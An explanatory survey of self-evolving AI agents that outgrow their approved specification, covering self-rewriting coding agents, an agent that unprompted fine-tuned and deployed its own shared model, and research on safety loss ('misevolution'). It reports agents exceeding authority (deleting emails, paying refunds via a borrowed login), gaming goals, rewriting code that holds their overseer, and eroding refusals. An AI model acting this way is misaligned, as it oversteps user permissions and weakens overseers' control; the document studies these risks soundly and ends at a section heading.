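# AI agents that outgrow their specification: capability growth, new roles, and the consequences for control and monitoring

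## What an agent's specification covers

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a payment service. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A chatbot answers and waits for the next question, whereas an agent plans a step, takes it, reads the outcome and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats that loop as what makes a system an agent. Self-driving cars and chess engines have such a loop too, but language-model agents can do a wider range of tasks. A model that can answer a question about a late parcel can usually also write a program or draft a contract, whether or not anyone wanted it to have those abilities.

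Before an agent starts work, somebody approves it for a job, based on evidence of what it can do and some idea of what it is allowed to do. A conventional program then stays the same until its makers release a new version, but an agent may change before then. It can store memories of past cases, acquire tools, rewrite its own code or go through another round of training, and it can end up doing work that nobody assigned to it. The approval may then no longer match the agent's abilities or the work it does.

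### The parts of an agent

Published accounts divide agents into different components. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight, including logging. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses four, which are model, memory, tools and workflow. This division is the most convenient for following change over time. Each of the four can change while the others stay the same.

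The model is the language model itself. It takes in text from the rest of the system and produces more text, which may be a reply, a plan or a request to run a tool. What it learned in training is stored in its parameters, a very large set of numbers that change only through further training. Memory is information that the agent keeps outside the parameters, such as notes on earlier cases, and that the system fetches when it seems relevant. Tools are programs that the model can call to look something up or to change something in the world. IMDA treats tools as the main limit on the range of an agent's actions. Its extreme case is the computer-use agent, whose tool is an entire computer with a browser, so it can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing. The workflow is the code and prompts that determine when the system calls the model, what inputs the model receives, and which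 other agents take part. The workflow also includes the agent's standing instructions, the text that describes the model's job.

Two agents with the same four parts can still differ in how far they will drift from the version that people approved. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes self-evolving agents from static ones by which of their parts they can change themselves, using their own experience and feedback. A static agent changes only when people change it. Shao and colleagues write self-evolution as a rule that produces new components from the old ones, the record of a task and the feedback.

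### What people approve

In an invented example, the managers of an online household goods shop approve an agent to answer customers' questions about orders. The agent's specification is the description they based their approval on, and it has four parts.

| Part | What it settles | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the work is for | Customers get prompt, correct answers about their orders |
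| Role | The agent's function in the larger task, with its duties and permissions | It answers questions, and passes complaints and refund requests to staff |
| Authority | What the people responsible have permitted | It may read order records and send replies; it may not change orders or pay out money |
| Tested conditions | The version, tasks, tools and data that the tests covered | Five hundred past questions, with the current model and two tools |

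A real company may have no such table. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain that development teams leave these decisions in prompts, tool definitions and runtime settings, where nobody reviews them as commitments. Their own template has more than four parts, adding rules for what the agent may remember, when it must hand over to a person, and how the specification is to stay valid as the system changes. It also sets levels of authority. In their worked example, a hospital agent that prepares patients for discharge may read charts on its own, may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and may never sign a discharge order. The template is a proposal, developed with advice from two practitioners, and nobody has yet shown that it works in a running hospital. The gap it addresses is easier to document. Arora and colleagues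 cite an index of 30 deployed agents, of which 25 disclose no internal safety evaluation and 23 have no third-party testing. Makers may well test without publishing, as they point out, but outsiders still can't tell what conditions the tests covered, so they can't fill in the fourth row of the table.

Role and authority overlap because a role carries permissions, but Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, give a reason to keep role separate. They ran teams of three agents, a planner, an executor and a reviewer, on mathematics problems. The reviewer's job was to criticise answers, but its approval also decided whether the team submitted an answer, and the team received a verdict and a hint only if it submitted one. In one exploratory run on 400 problems, they kept the role descriptions but forced the team to submit in every round. The share of wrong first answers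 that the team went on to correct rose from 0.198 to 0.613. A role description should therefore cover what the holder of the role gets to decide as well as the work, since those decisions can matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues also note that older research on multi-agent systems defined roles formally, separately from whoever filled them, and with norms that the system could enforce, whereas a role prompt states the same duties in prose, "with nothing to make them bind".

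### Capability, authority and disposition

Capability is what an agent is able to do, whether or not it is permitted to. Authority is what the people responsible for it have permitted. Disposition, which some researchers call propensity, is what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. People often conflate these. IMDA's framework, for example, gives "authority" and "capabilities" as alternative names for the range of actions open to an agent. Conflating them may do little harm if the agent never changes, but it hides most of what can go wrong when the agent does change, because any one of the three can change while the other two stay the same.

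An agent's capability can change without a change in what it is authorized to do or what it actually does. Suppose a software update at the hospital makes the login that the discharge agent uses to read charts also work for signing orders. The hospital still forbids the agent to sign orders, and the agent still hands every order to a clinician. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) divide capability into competence (what the agent can work out or plan) and affordance (what its tools let it attempt), so the update changes only affordance. They argue that neither kind of gain justifies wider authority by itself.

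*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) illustrates authority with the example of a trading agent. Its owners test it in ordinary markets and let it trade by itself. When a severe market disruption takes prices outside anything the tests covered, the owners restrict it to making recommendations. The agent's model, strategy, tools and credentials are unchanged.

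Shao and colleagues describe a change in disposition, in which a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings starts offering refunds that nobody requested. The agent could presumably issue refunds all along, and had permission to, so tests of ability would miss the new tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes roughly this point, attributing some failures to a propensity that distorts decisions rather than to a lack of skill. Disposition also depends on more than the model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a method that shifts a model along a scale for each propensity by changing the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Rewriting a paragraph in the workflow can therefore change what an agent tends to do without any retraining.

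In ordinary software, access rules determine both what a program can do and what it is allowed to do, so the difference between capability and authority is easy to overlook. An administrator lists which accounts may delete which records, and a program without permission fails when it tries. Agents have access rules too, but they receive much of their authority through instructions in natural language. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks an agent to look through an inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails. No important message is lost, but the agent exceeded its authority, because the user had asked only for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues build their tests around such cases and write the limits of each task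 into what they call an authorization contract.

Shajari comes close to proposing that everything go into access rules, because a role prompt steers an agent without setting any limit that a system can enforce. Under this proposal, each consequential action would be checked at the point where it takes effect. That seems right for payments and signatures. It works less well for the inbox, where the user may want the agent to delete some messages tomorrow and a rule about deletion can't identify which deletions the user would welcome. Developers also want agents to infer what instructions leave out. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company ranks instructions by level of authority and expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details by itself while keeping side effects under control. Some of the boundary will therefore always depend on how the agent interprets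 a sentence, and that interpretation can change when its model or memory does.

### Outgrowing a specification

After some months, the shop's agent has a memory of several thousand past cases. It has written a small tool that finds similar complaints and works out what the staff paid each time. When customers ask about a refund, the agent now tells them how much they will get. The staff find its figures sensible and approve them without much thought. The agent then discovers that the shop's payment service accepts requests from the login it uses to read orders, and it begins to pay the refunds itself.

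An agent outgrows its specification when it changes after approval so that some part of the specification no longer describes it. The shop's agent did so in three ways. The tool gave it an ability the managers hadn't tested. It gained a function beyond its assigned role once its figures determined what customers received. It also made payments it had no authority to make. These changes often happen in that order, but they don't have to. If the staff had kept approving every payment, the agent would have taken over the decision in practice without exceeding its authority, and a log of forbidden actions would have stayed empty. The unauthorised payments also required some carelessness by the shop. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that organisations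 often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. One of its scenarios is about a purchasing agent whose owners reviewed its permissions only once, when they first deployed it.

The inbox agent exceeded its authority, but nothing in the story suggests that it had changed since its owner took it on. If it would have deleted those messages on its first day, the specification was wrong from the start and the agent did not outgrow it. A single record of overstepping isn't enough to tell whether an agent has changed or its specification was always wrong. That also requires knowing how the agent behaved when it was approved, which is one practical reason to record the conditions it was tested under.

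Outgrowing is also easy to confuse with specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of a goal but not its purpose. In the joint guidance's example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. "Specification" there means only the stated goal. An agent can game a goal as soon as it is deployed, without any change to its parts. It can also outgrow its specification while serving the goal very well; the shop's refunds, for example, might all be fair. Real incidents can fit more than one category. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on news reports of an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The agency classed this as specification gaming, and it was also action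 that the user had not explicitly approved. Without evidence that the assistant had changed, it was not outgrowing.

An agent's inputs can change while the agent itself stays the same. Shajari's trading agent met a market that its tests had not covered. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that moves from editing files to releasing them, where a mistake does far more harm, although no part of the agent has changed. Both situations may call for a review of the agent's permissions. A record of changes to the agent's parts would reveal the shop's new tool but not the market crash.

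### Three hard cases

Suppose the shop's agent gets better at its job and answers 95% of questions correctly instead of 90%. This is capability growth without outgrowing the specification, because the agent's purpose, role and authority still fit. One could argue that the tested conditions no longer fit, since the managers tested an agent without these memories, but then any agent that remembers anything would outgrow its specification on its first day, and the term would be useless. The higher score doesn't show, however, that only accuracy has changed. Shajari distinguishes between a test result being valid, meaning authentic and unexpired, and being applicable to the current version of the agent. A result can stay valid but stop being applicable when the agent changes, though it can still apply if its stated scope already covers changes of that kind. Otherwise the shop should check more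 than accuracy, including whether the agent still passes refund requests to the staff. Arora and colleagues likewise advise teams upgrading a model to retest the limits of its authority and the conditions for calling in a person.

Suppose customers start asking the agent to compare products or to write complaints to the delivery company. At first only the inputs have changed, and the agent hasn't outgrown its specification even if it answers. A rough test is to give it last month's questions again and see whether it handles them as before. But an agent with a memory changes as it handles new requests. It stores the complaints that worked, perhaps writes a template, and begins to offer the service to customers who never asked. By then it has taken on a function that the managers did not assign, and the change can't be traced to any single request. New inputs and a changed agent are different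 things, but they soon become hard to tell apart when the agent learns from its work.

In the last case, the maker replaces the agent's model with a stronger one overnight. The agent did nothing, so this is not autonomous growth, and some would prefer to call the result a new agent. The name makes no difference to the shop, because the approval rests on tests of the old model either way. Shajari argues that evidence about one model can cease to apply once an untested one replaces it. Zhang and Zhang add that a swap can end an old permission even when the agent's possible actions stay the same, if the user granted that permission on condition that a particular provider supplied the model. If the stronger model can do things that nobody tested, the agent has outgrown its specification, and whether the law then requires fresh approval is a separate question. In one respect the swap is the easiest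 of these changes to manage, because it happens on a specific date and the managers can rerun their tests that morning if the maker tells them, whereas the memory of several thousand cases built up a little every day.

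## How an agent's capabilities grow after it is approved

The shop's agent built its memory out of thousands of ordinary conversations, and a short formula describes how each of them changed it. Shao and colleagues write the changeable parts of an agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W), which stands for model, memory, tools and workflow. While the agent works on a task it produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations it met and actions it took. Afterwards it receives feedback r, which may come from outside, like a customer's rating, or from the agent's own assessment of its work. An update rule f then produces the parts that the agent will use for its next task:

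θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The rule f runs again after each task, on the parts it has already updated, so small changes add up. The designer of a self-improving agent looks for an f that gives the highest total utility over a long series of tasks, and utility usually means performance. That total doesn't include the agent's role and authority, so a designer who wants the agent to stay within them has to build them into the feedback or restrict what f may change.

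### One cycle of each route

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent why a parcel's tracking page hasn't updated in four days. The agent finds that the parcel is waiting at a regional depot, tells the customer, and gets a good rating.

The easiest way for the agent to learn from the case is through memory. The agent saves a note that this carrier's parcels often wait at that depot for several days, and the system fetches the note when a similar question comes in. Existing agents differ in how much they keep. According to Shao and colleagues, AgentNet saves whole trajectories, including failures, while a coding agent called SE-Agent condenses its past attempts into strategies.

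Building a new tool takes more work at the start. The agent writes a small program that looks up depot delays and estimates an arrival date, tries it on this parcel, and adds it to the tools it can call. A system called Alita works this way and wraps its programs in a standard interface so that it can reuse them. An agent can also download a finished tool from a public code site such as GitHub, which is quicker but brings in code that nobody at the shop has read.

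A change of workflow is usually based on more than one case. Suppose the ratings show that the agent often promises delivery dates that turn out to be wrong. An optimising program adds a second call to the model to check each draft against the order record, runs the old and new versions on past questions, and keeps the better one. AFlow, the method that Shao and colleagues tested, searches through many such workflows with a technique best known from game-playing programs.

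Changing the model requires access to its parameters, which the shop has only if it runs an open-weights model (one whose maker has published the parameters) on its own machines. The agent could then write practice questions about late parcels, answer them, and train on the answers that pass a check. Absolute-Zero, for example, is a single model that sets itself coding problems and solves them. SEAgent, which operates a computer, finds the steps at which it failed and generates harder tasks as it improves. An agent may not need a training run. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters edits those parameters directly and gains 6.6 points on problems it hasn't seen.

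These routes differ in what staff can inspect. Staff can read a note or a tool and delete it if they don't like it, although reading several thousand notes is much harder. A retrained model has nothing comparable to read, so the main practical way to find out what it does is to test it.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Tools and workflows consist largely of code, so an agent that programs well can improve them directly. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave a coding agent its own code to improve. In each round, the newest version attempts a set of benchmark tasks. The best version so far then reviews its predecessors' results, picks something to improve, and writes the next version. The researchers ranked versions by a score that gave half the weight to success rate and a quarter each to low cost and speed.

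The run lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000 in model fees. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 17% to 53%. It reached 47% in round 9, fell to 27% in round 13 and rose to 53% in round 14. With only 50 tasks, some of that swing is probably chance, but the overall rise is too large to be due to chance alone.

The improvements were mundane. At first the agent could only overwrite whole files, but it soon wrote itself tools for editing parts of them. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. The same method achieved little on hard mathematics and science questions. The underlying models already answered these well, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning steps the agent added interrupted models trained to reason by themselves. Rewriting the code around a model seems to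 help most when poor tools limit it.

The program also contained an overseer, a second language model that could stop the agent. Every 30 seconds, it checked whether the agent had got stuck or strayed from its task. The overseer was part of the code that the agent was free to rewrite.

Building only on the best version so far may discard a change that helps only in combination with a later one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by keeping an archive of variants. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding tasks instead.

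The archive starts with one agent. In each iteration the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its code to make a child. The child enters the archive if it can still run and edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, so the system can return to a branch that looked unpromising.

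After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%, and two of its ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, so that each new version replaced the last, and found that one bad change made later improvements harder. When the original agent did all the rewriting, the gains came early and then levelled off. These scores are low by current standards, but the model stayed the same throughout the SWE-bench run, so the whole improvement in that run came from changes to the code around the model.

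That code also changed how much the agent improved with a newer model. When Zhang and colleagues switched the starting agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score stayed about the same, at 19.0%. In the evolved agent, the same change raised the score from 50% to 59.5%. A company that tested the new model only in a plain set-up would have seen almost no difference, even though its own agent, using the tools it had written, became clearly better.

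The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change one part of its improvement process, the hand-written procedure that analysed each agent's failures and identified what it should work on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on such systems, describes the general problem that a fixed improvement algorithm written by people limits how far an agent can improve.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same first author, moved most of f into θ. A hyperagent is one program with two components, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies the program, including the meta agent itself. In one set of runs, hyperagents learned both to predict which research papers a conference had accepted and to design rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The median score rose from 0 to 0.710 on unseen papers and from 0.060 to 0.372 on a new robot task.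 The first gain is exaggerated, because the starting agent scored zero for failing to give its answers in the required format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of zero on both tests. A version that the researchers adapted by hand for these subjects reached 0.590 and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. The hyperagents probably did the adapting that people would otherwise have had to do.

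A second experiment tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general. The researchers froze the meta agents of hyperagents from the earlier runs and had them develop graders for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a subject new to them. In 50 iterations, the original meta agent produced graders with a median score of 0.0. The experienced meta agents, starting from the same simple task agent, improved the score by 0.620. They brought useful code from the earlier runs, where one hyperagent had written a tracker that compared scores across generations and a memory that recorded why particular changes had failed, including a correction that left the agent accepting 94% of papers.

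### Growth in working systems

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for improving agents in daily use, where complaints and half-finished conversations take the place of a clear benchmark score and users expect the agent to stay available. The system scans an agent's conversations for poor answers, accepts complaints from users, and collects the failures in a batch. A separate coding agent then diagnoses the fault and edits the workflow code that routes messages and runs tools. Isolated copies of the new version replay the failed tasks. If they do well enough, the system notifies the user and waits for permission to install the new version. It restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks.

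Cai and colleagues tried this on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with two office auditing tasks, each in Chinese and English. The assistant had been bundling several lookups into one command, and the results came back merged, so it gave partial answers and sometimes attached the wrong customer's name to a ticket. The new version added 177 lines of code to block such commands and give hints for doing the lookups separately. The mean score on the four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 in one cycle, with the same model.

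The final test used the same four tasks that had supplied the failures, so the result shows that MOSS can repair known faults but gives little evidence about wider ability. Only one task ended with an average above the pass mark of 0.75. The test also approved the installation automatically. In normal use, the user would have to give permission before the agent's improvement took effect, so the growth would be only partly autonomous.

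*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Hope that has been changing its own code since February 2026 while talking to people by web chat, voice, email and other channels. By 6 August it had run for 161 days and dealt with about 3,600 people, and its model use had cost $110,600. Some of its changes come from what the researchers call free evolution, in which its task is to improve itself and finishing one improvement can schedule the next. Others start with ordinary work. For example, after people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. It also found that its reviews of its own code were failing because they contained too much text for the model, so it wrote a method for selecting the most important files. Users can suggest changes, but Hope decides which ones to pursue.

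Over those 161 days Hope's code changed 1,085 times, and the agent wrote 94.2% of the changes. A panel of language models normally reviews each proposed change, and it recently blocked 63.5% of them. The review therefore has an effect, but Hope also proposes many changes its reviewers consider bad, and the block rate doesn't measure how many bad changes they approved. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots.

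It is harder to say how much more capable Hope has become. The researchers report excellent benchmark results for the Ouroboros software, such as 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, but they used frozen versions that could not evolve during the test. Hope is also a single agent, with no unchanged copy to compare it with. The deployment is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep modifying itself for months while in use, but much weaker evidence of how much more capable it becomes.

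Hope's design also allows a less obvious kind of growth. An agent that can edit its configuration may be able to send its requests to a different model, perhaps a stronger one or one that refuses less, without changing the interface users see. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore log such a switch as a configuration change and keep control over it in the operator's channel.

### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

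These systems were all built to improve themselves. But in September 2026 the security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes an experiment where an agent changed its own model without being instructed to. The experiment used one open-weights model for two jobs, as a company might plausibly do to save money. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent maintained. Both copies loaded from the same saved set of parameters.

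The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, if a user asked for a new column in a table showing each rating minus 1.09, the application had to produce the line of kelp that would add it. Before the agent started work, the application scored 0% on a set of kelp queries reserved for testing, so any later success was easy to attribute to the agent.

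Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, parameters or deployment. The agent could repair either the application or the model, because it had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training software, the model's parameters, and the means to deploy a new model. It concluded that the shared model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it (trained it further on a limited set of examples), and deployed the result. The application now ran on the new model, and so would every later copy of the coding agent.

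Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to training tools and parameters, and less often when the environment offered a clear way to fix the application instead. Capable models suggested it even without any hint of it in the task or the code they were working on. Agents were less reliable at carrying out the plan than at proposing it, since a complete update required them to train a working model and put it into service.

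The new model could also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to kelp. Irregular showed that a model retrained by an agent could absorb sensitive information and repeat it after it lost access to the source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned, one of several kinds of safety loss that researchers have found after self-improvement. Because the application and the coding agent shared a model, both inherited the change.

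A single repair could change both the agent's capability and its disposition without changing its authority. Nobody had told the agent whether it could retrain the model. It had a fault to fix, and training was a reasonable way to fix it. The agent need not have wanted to improve itself, and it could be incidental that it ran on the same model.

Irregular designed the experiment to make this choice possible by supplying both the training software and the deployment path, and by using a language that no model could have encountered before. A company whose agent runs on a commercial model, without access to the parameters, doesn't face this particular risk. The result shows that an ordinary maintenance request can lead an agent to modify itself, but how often this happens in real companies will depend on how many of them leave all the necessary tools accessible to an agent.

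### Growth by the agent, growth by its maker and recursive self-improvement

Growth is autonomous when the agent causes it, as when the shop's agent saves a note or Hope rewrites its code. People may still have set the conditions. For example, researchers chose the benchmarks for the Darwin Gödel Machine and started each run. An overnight model swap is not autonomous growth, because the maker carries it out.

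Makers also increasingly use AI for their own part of the work. Walsh (2026), in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*, reports that AI has written 80% of the codebase of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (doubleAI, 2026) describes an agent that the company placed inside another network's training run. The agent reads the network's internal state to find out what the network is failing to learn, then changes the training data, the objective, the rule for updating parameters or the architecture while training continues. If a maker used this method on the shop's model, that would still count as growth by the maker.

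Recursive self-improvement is the stronger claim that each gain makes the next one come faster. People sometimes use the term more loosely. Cline's *recursive self improvement for coding agents* applies it to a 17-hour run in which a coding agent, after one main prompt and a few nudges, raised its own score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 88.8%, above the Ouroboros result. This is impressive autonomous growth, but it is recursive in the strict sense only if the improved versions found further improvements faster than the first version did.

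The round-by-round scores from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* allow a rough check of this kind. On the SWE-bench tasks, improvement slowed, with the best score so far rising by 21 percentage points in the first four rounds, 9 in the next five, and 6 in the five after that. This doesn't prove that recursive improvement is impossible, because the remaining tasks were presumably harder and the underlying model never changed.

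The Darwin Gödel Machine provides better evidence that one gain can help with the next, because it kept improving after the version with a fixed rewriter had levelled off. The best evidence comes from the hyperagents, whose meta agents became better at producing improvements and kept that advantage in a new subject. The advantage shrank, however, when hyperagents with earlier experience and those starting from scratch could both keep improving themselves. After 200 iterations on mathematics grading, the experienced group reached a median of 0.640 and the other group reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues write that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They kept the model, tasks and evaluation method fixed, and in the main experiments the hyperagents also couldn't change how the system selected parents.

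The experiments clearly show autonomous growth, and they show agents getting better at improving agents, but they don't show recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Letting models edit their own parameters removes one of the limits, the frozen model. Scores in that work rose over eight successive sessions, but scores can rise even when the gains stay constant or shrink. To show that the gains accelerate, researchers would have to measure how much improvement each generation achieves with the same time and computing power.

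If AI starts to speed up the development of new models, this may well happen first at the companies that make them, because they can change the model, the training method and the surrounding code together. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to whether this is happening. A company could have AI write 80% of its code and still wait just as long for each new model, if progress is limited by computing power or the time needed for experiments.

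## How growth can weaken safe behaviour

The scores that guide an agent's self-improvement leave out much of the behaviour that model makers try to instil through safety training, such as refusing to write malware or checking before a risky action. An agent can therefore raise its scores while losing some of that behaviour. Shao and colleagues use the term misevolution for self-improvement that takes an unintended direction and does harm. They looked for it in all four parts of an agent.

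### What sets misevolution apart

Misevolution can happen without an attack or misuse. It needs neither someone who wants to change the agent, for example by planting false notes in its memory, nor someone who gives a working agent a harmful task. If the shop's agent begins to offer refunds because customers who got refunds rated it highly, the customers, the staff and the makers may all have acted in good faith. These problems can combine, since an agent that refuses less is easier to misuse. Most of the experiments measure misevolution by sending an agent harmful requests before and after it improves.

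In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that four open models became substantially more dishonest on a general test when as little as 1% of their otherwise clean training data consisted of wrong medical answers. People choose the bad examples in such experiments, whereas a self-improving agent produces its own training material, possibly without anyone checking it. But the paper also found that dishonesty rose when models were trained on their own conversations, selected for high ratings from simulated users with biased preferences. An agent that learns from its customers' ratings is in much the same position.

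### Training on its own problems

Absolute-Zero, the model that sets itself coding problems, comes in four versions with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues tested each version on harmful requests before and after its self-training. On the 400 requests in HarmBench, the share of safe answers fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points in every version. Chance could explain a drop of 4.5 points, or 18 answers, in any one version, but all four also lost between 5.7 and 9.4 points on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. Before self-training, the two versions that specialise in code refused about a third of requests for malicious programs. Afterwards they refused 0.6% and 5.0%. The smaller of these two improved from 54.0% to 72.6% on a standard set of mathematics problems.

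SEAgent, the computer-operating agent, also became less safe in its actions. On 140 risky computer tasks, its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks with phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks with CAPTCHAs. Some of the overall rise may reflect greater skill, because the original agent was bad at using a computer and presumably failed at some harmful tasks. But in most categories, the retrained agent also set out to do something unsafe more often. In one test, a user wanted a horrific picture inserted into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, and the retrained one started editing.

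A model can become less safe even when its training examples are harmless. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions that one Absolute-Zero model had generated and found coding exercises with no explicitly harmful content. They then trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, without the trial and error of self-play. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. They suspect that pressure to perform is the main cause of the decline, but the comparison can't establish this because both methods trained the model to solve the same kind of problem.

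The usual explanation is that safety training is shallow. Developers add it late, and further training for another purpose can overwrite it. This can't fully explain the result for Absolute-Zero, because at least two of its versions started from base models, which normally haven't had dedicated safety training. It fits AgentGen better, a planning agent that also became less safe and was trained from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training. All of these models are small or old by current standards. The newer studies of self-improving agents mostly don't change the model's parameters, so it remains unclear how much safety a current frontier model would lose by training itself in this way. Irregular's experiment, in which retraining removed a refusal, at least suggests that the problem persists.

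### Memories of finished work

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, the coding agent that remembers strategies from past attempts, using Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weights model. They ran it for three rounds on 50 software repair tasks, then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Without the memory, it refused 99.4% of the requests and completed 0.6%. With the memory, it refused 54.4% and completed 20.6%. The other 25% of its answers received middle scores, which the grading scale gives to code that is irrelevant or only partly works. Refusals therefore fell by more than twice as much as completions rose, so a test that counted only refusals would have exaggerated the harm.

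The comparison is also flawed because the prompt that contained the memory differed from the original in two ways, either of which might have changed the agent's behaviour. It told the agent to use its past strategies to complete the current task, and it was much longer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, controlled for length. They let agents based on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gather memories from harmless web and household tasks, and all seven then complied with harmful requests more often. For five of the models, they also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o complied with 37% of a set of harmful browser tasks at first, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the memories was responsible for the increase.

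That content consists mostly of ways to get things done. An agent that has stored only finished tasks has many examples of how to proceed but none of when to stop. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and in most of them the agent had followed a normally harmless procedure in a setting where it was dangerous. But in 18% to 39% of these cases in the household tests, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent was not necessarily more willing to do harm, but it could now carry out a request that it had previously bungled.

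An agent's memory may also include ratings, and the agent can learn to pursue high ratings instead of doing its job properly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, asking it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with good ratings. This was one run with few questions, so the exact round means little, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

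A larger test used memories written by the researchers. Its 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent six past interactions and statistics on how satisfied users had been with each possible action. In one medical case, the memory listed a success rate of 99% for reassurance and 1% for an immediate hospital visit. When the next patient had been shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised rest and deep breathing, citing the satisfaction scores. In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 4 told the patient to call an ambulance despite the scores. None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without the memories. With them, in one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 39 unsafe answers out of 40 and GPT-5 gave 14.

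Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers and may be a poor judge of those from Gemini models, but human reviewers disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 answers for any model. The hand-written memories are a bigger problem because they were made extremely one-sided and the prompt defined success as a user rating of at least 90. The published instructions for a simulated customer in a sales scenario go further and reserve high ratings for an agent that lies about a drone. These tests show that many models will follow badly skewed feedback, but they give little idea of how often real feedback is that skewed.

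Liu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original study, repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models in February 2026. In customer service, the unsafe rate of ten models rose from 0% or 10% without memories to 90% or 100% with them. In sales, the same ten models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases without memories, so the memories can explain only part of their unsafe behaviour there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four fields, but this result doesn't extend to every kind of memory. In the household tests by Zhao and colleagues, where the memories came from ordinary completed tasks, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 30.1% to 39.0%.

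Memories can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some of them rewrote the file that contains their core instructions. The researchers then gave one of the rewritten files to four models and tested them on 30 prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. Successful attacks fell by one for two of the models, by three for another and by six for the fourth. Security happened to be a popular topic on Moltbook, and 34 of the top 100 posts dealt with safety awareness. The numbers are small, but they fit the other results, in which an agent's behaviour also depends heavily on what it stores.

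### Tools with hidden assumptions

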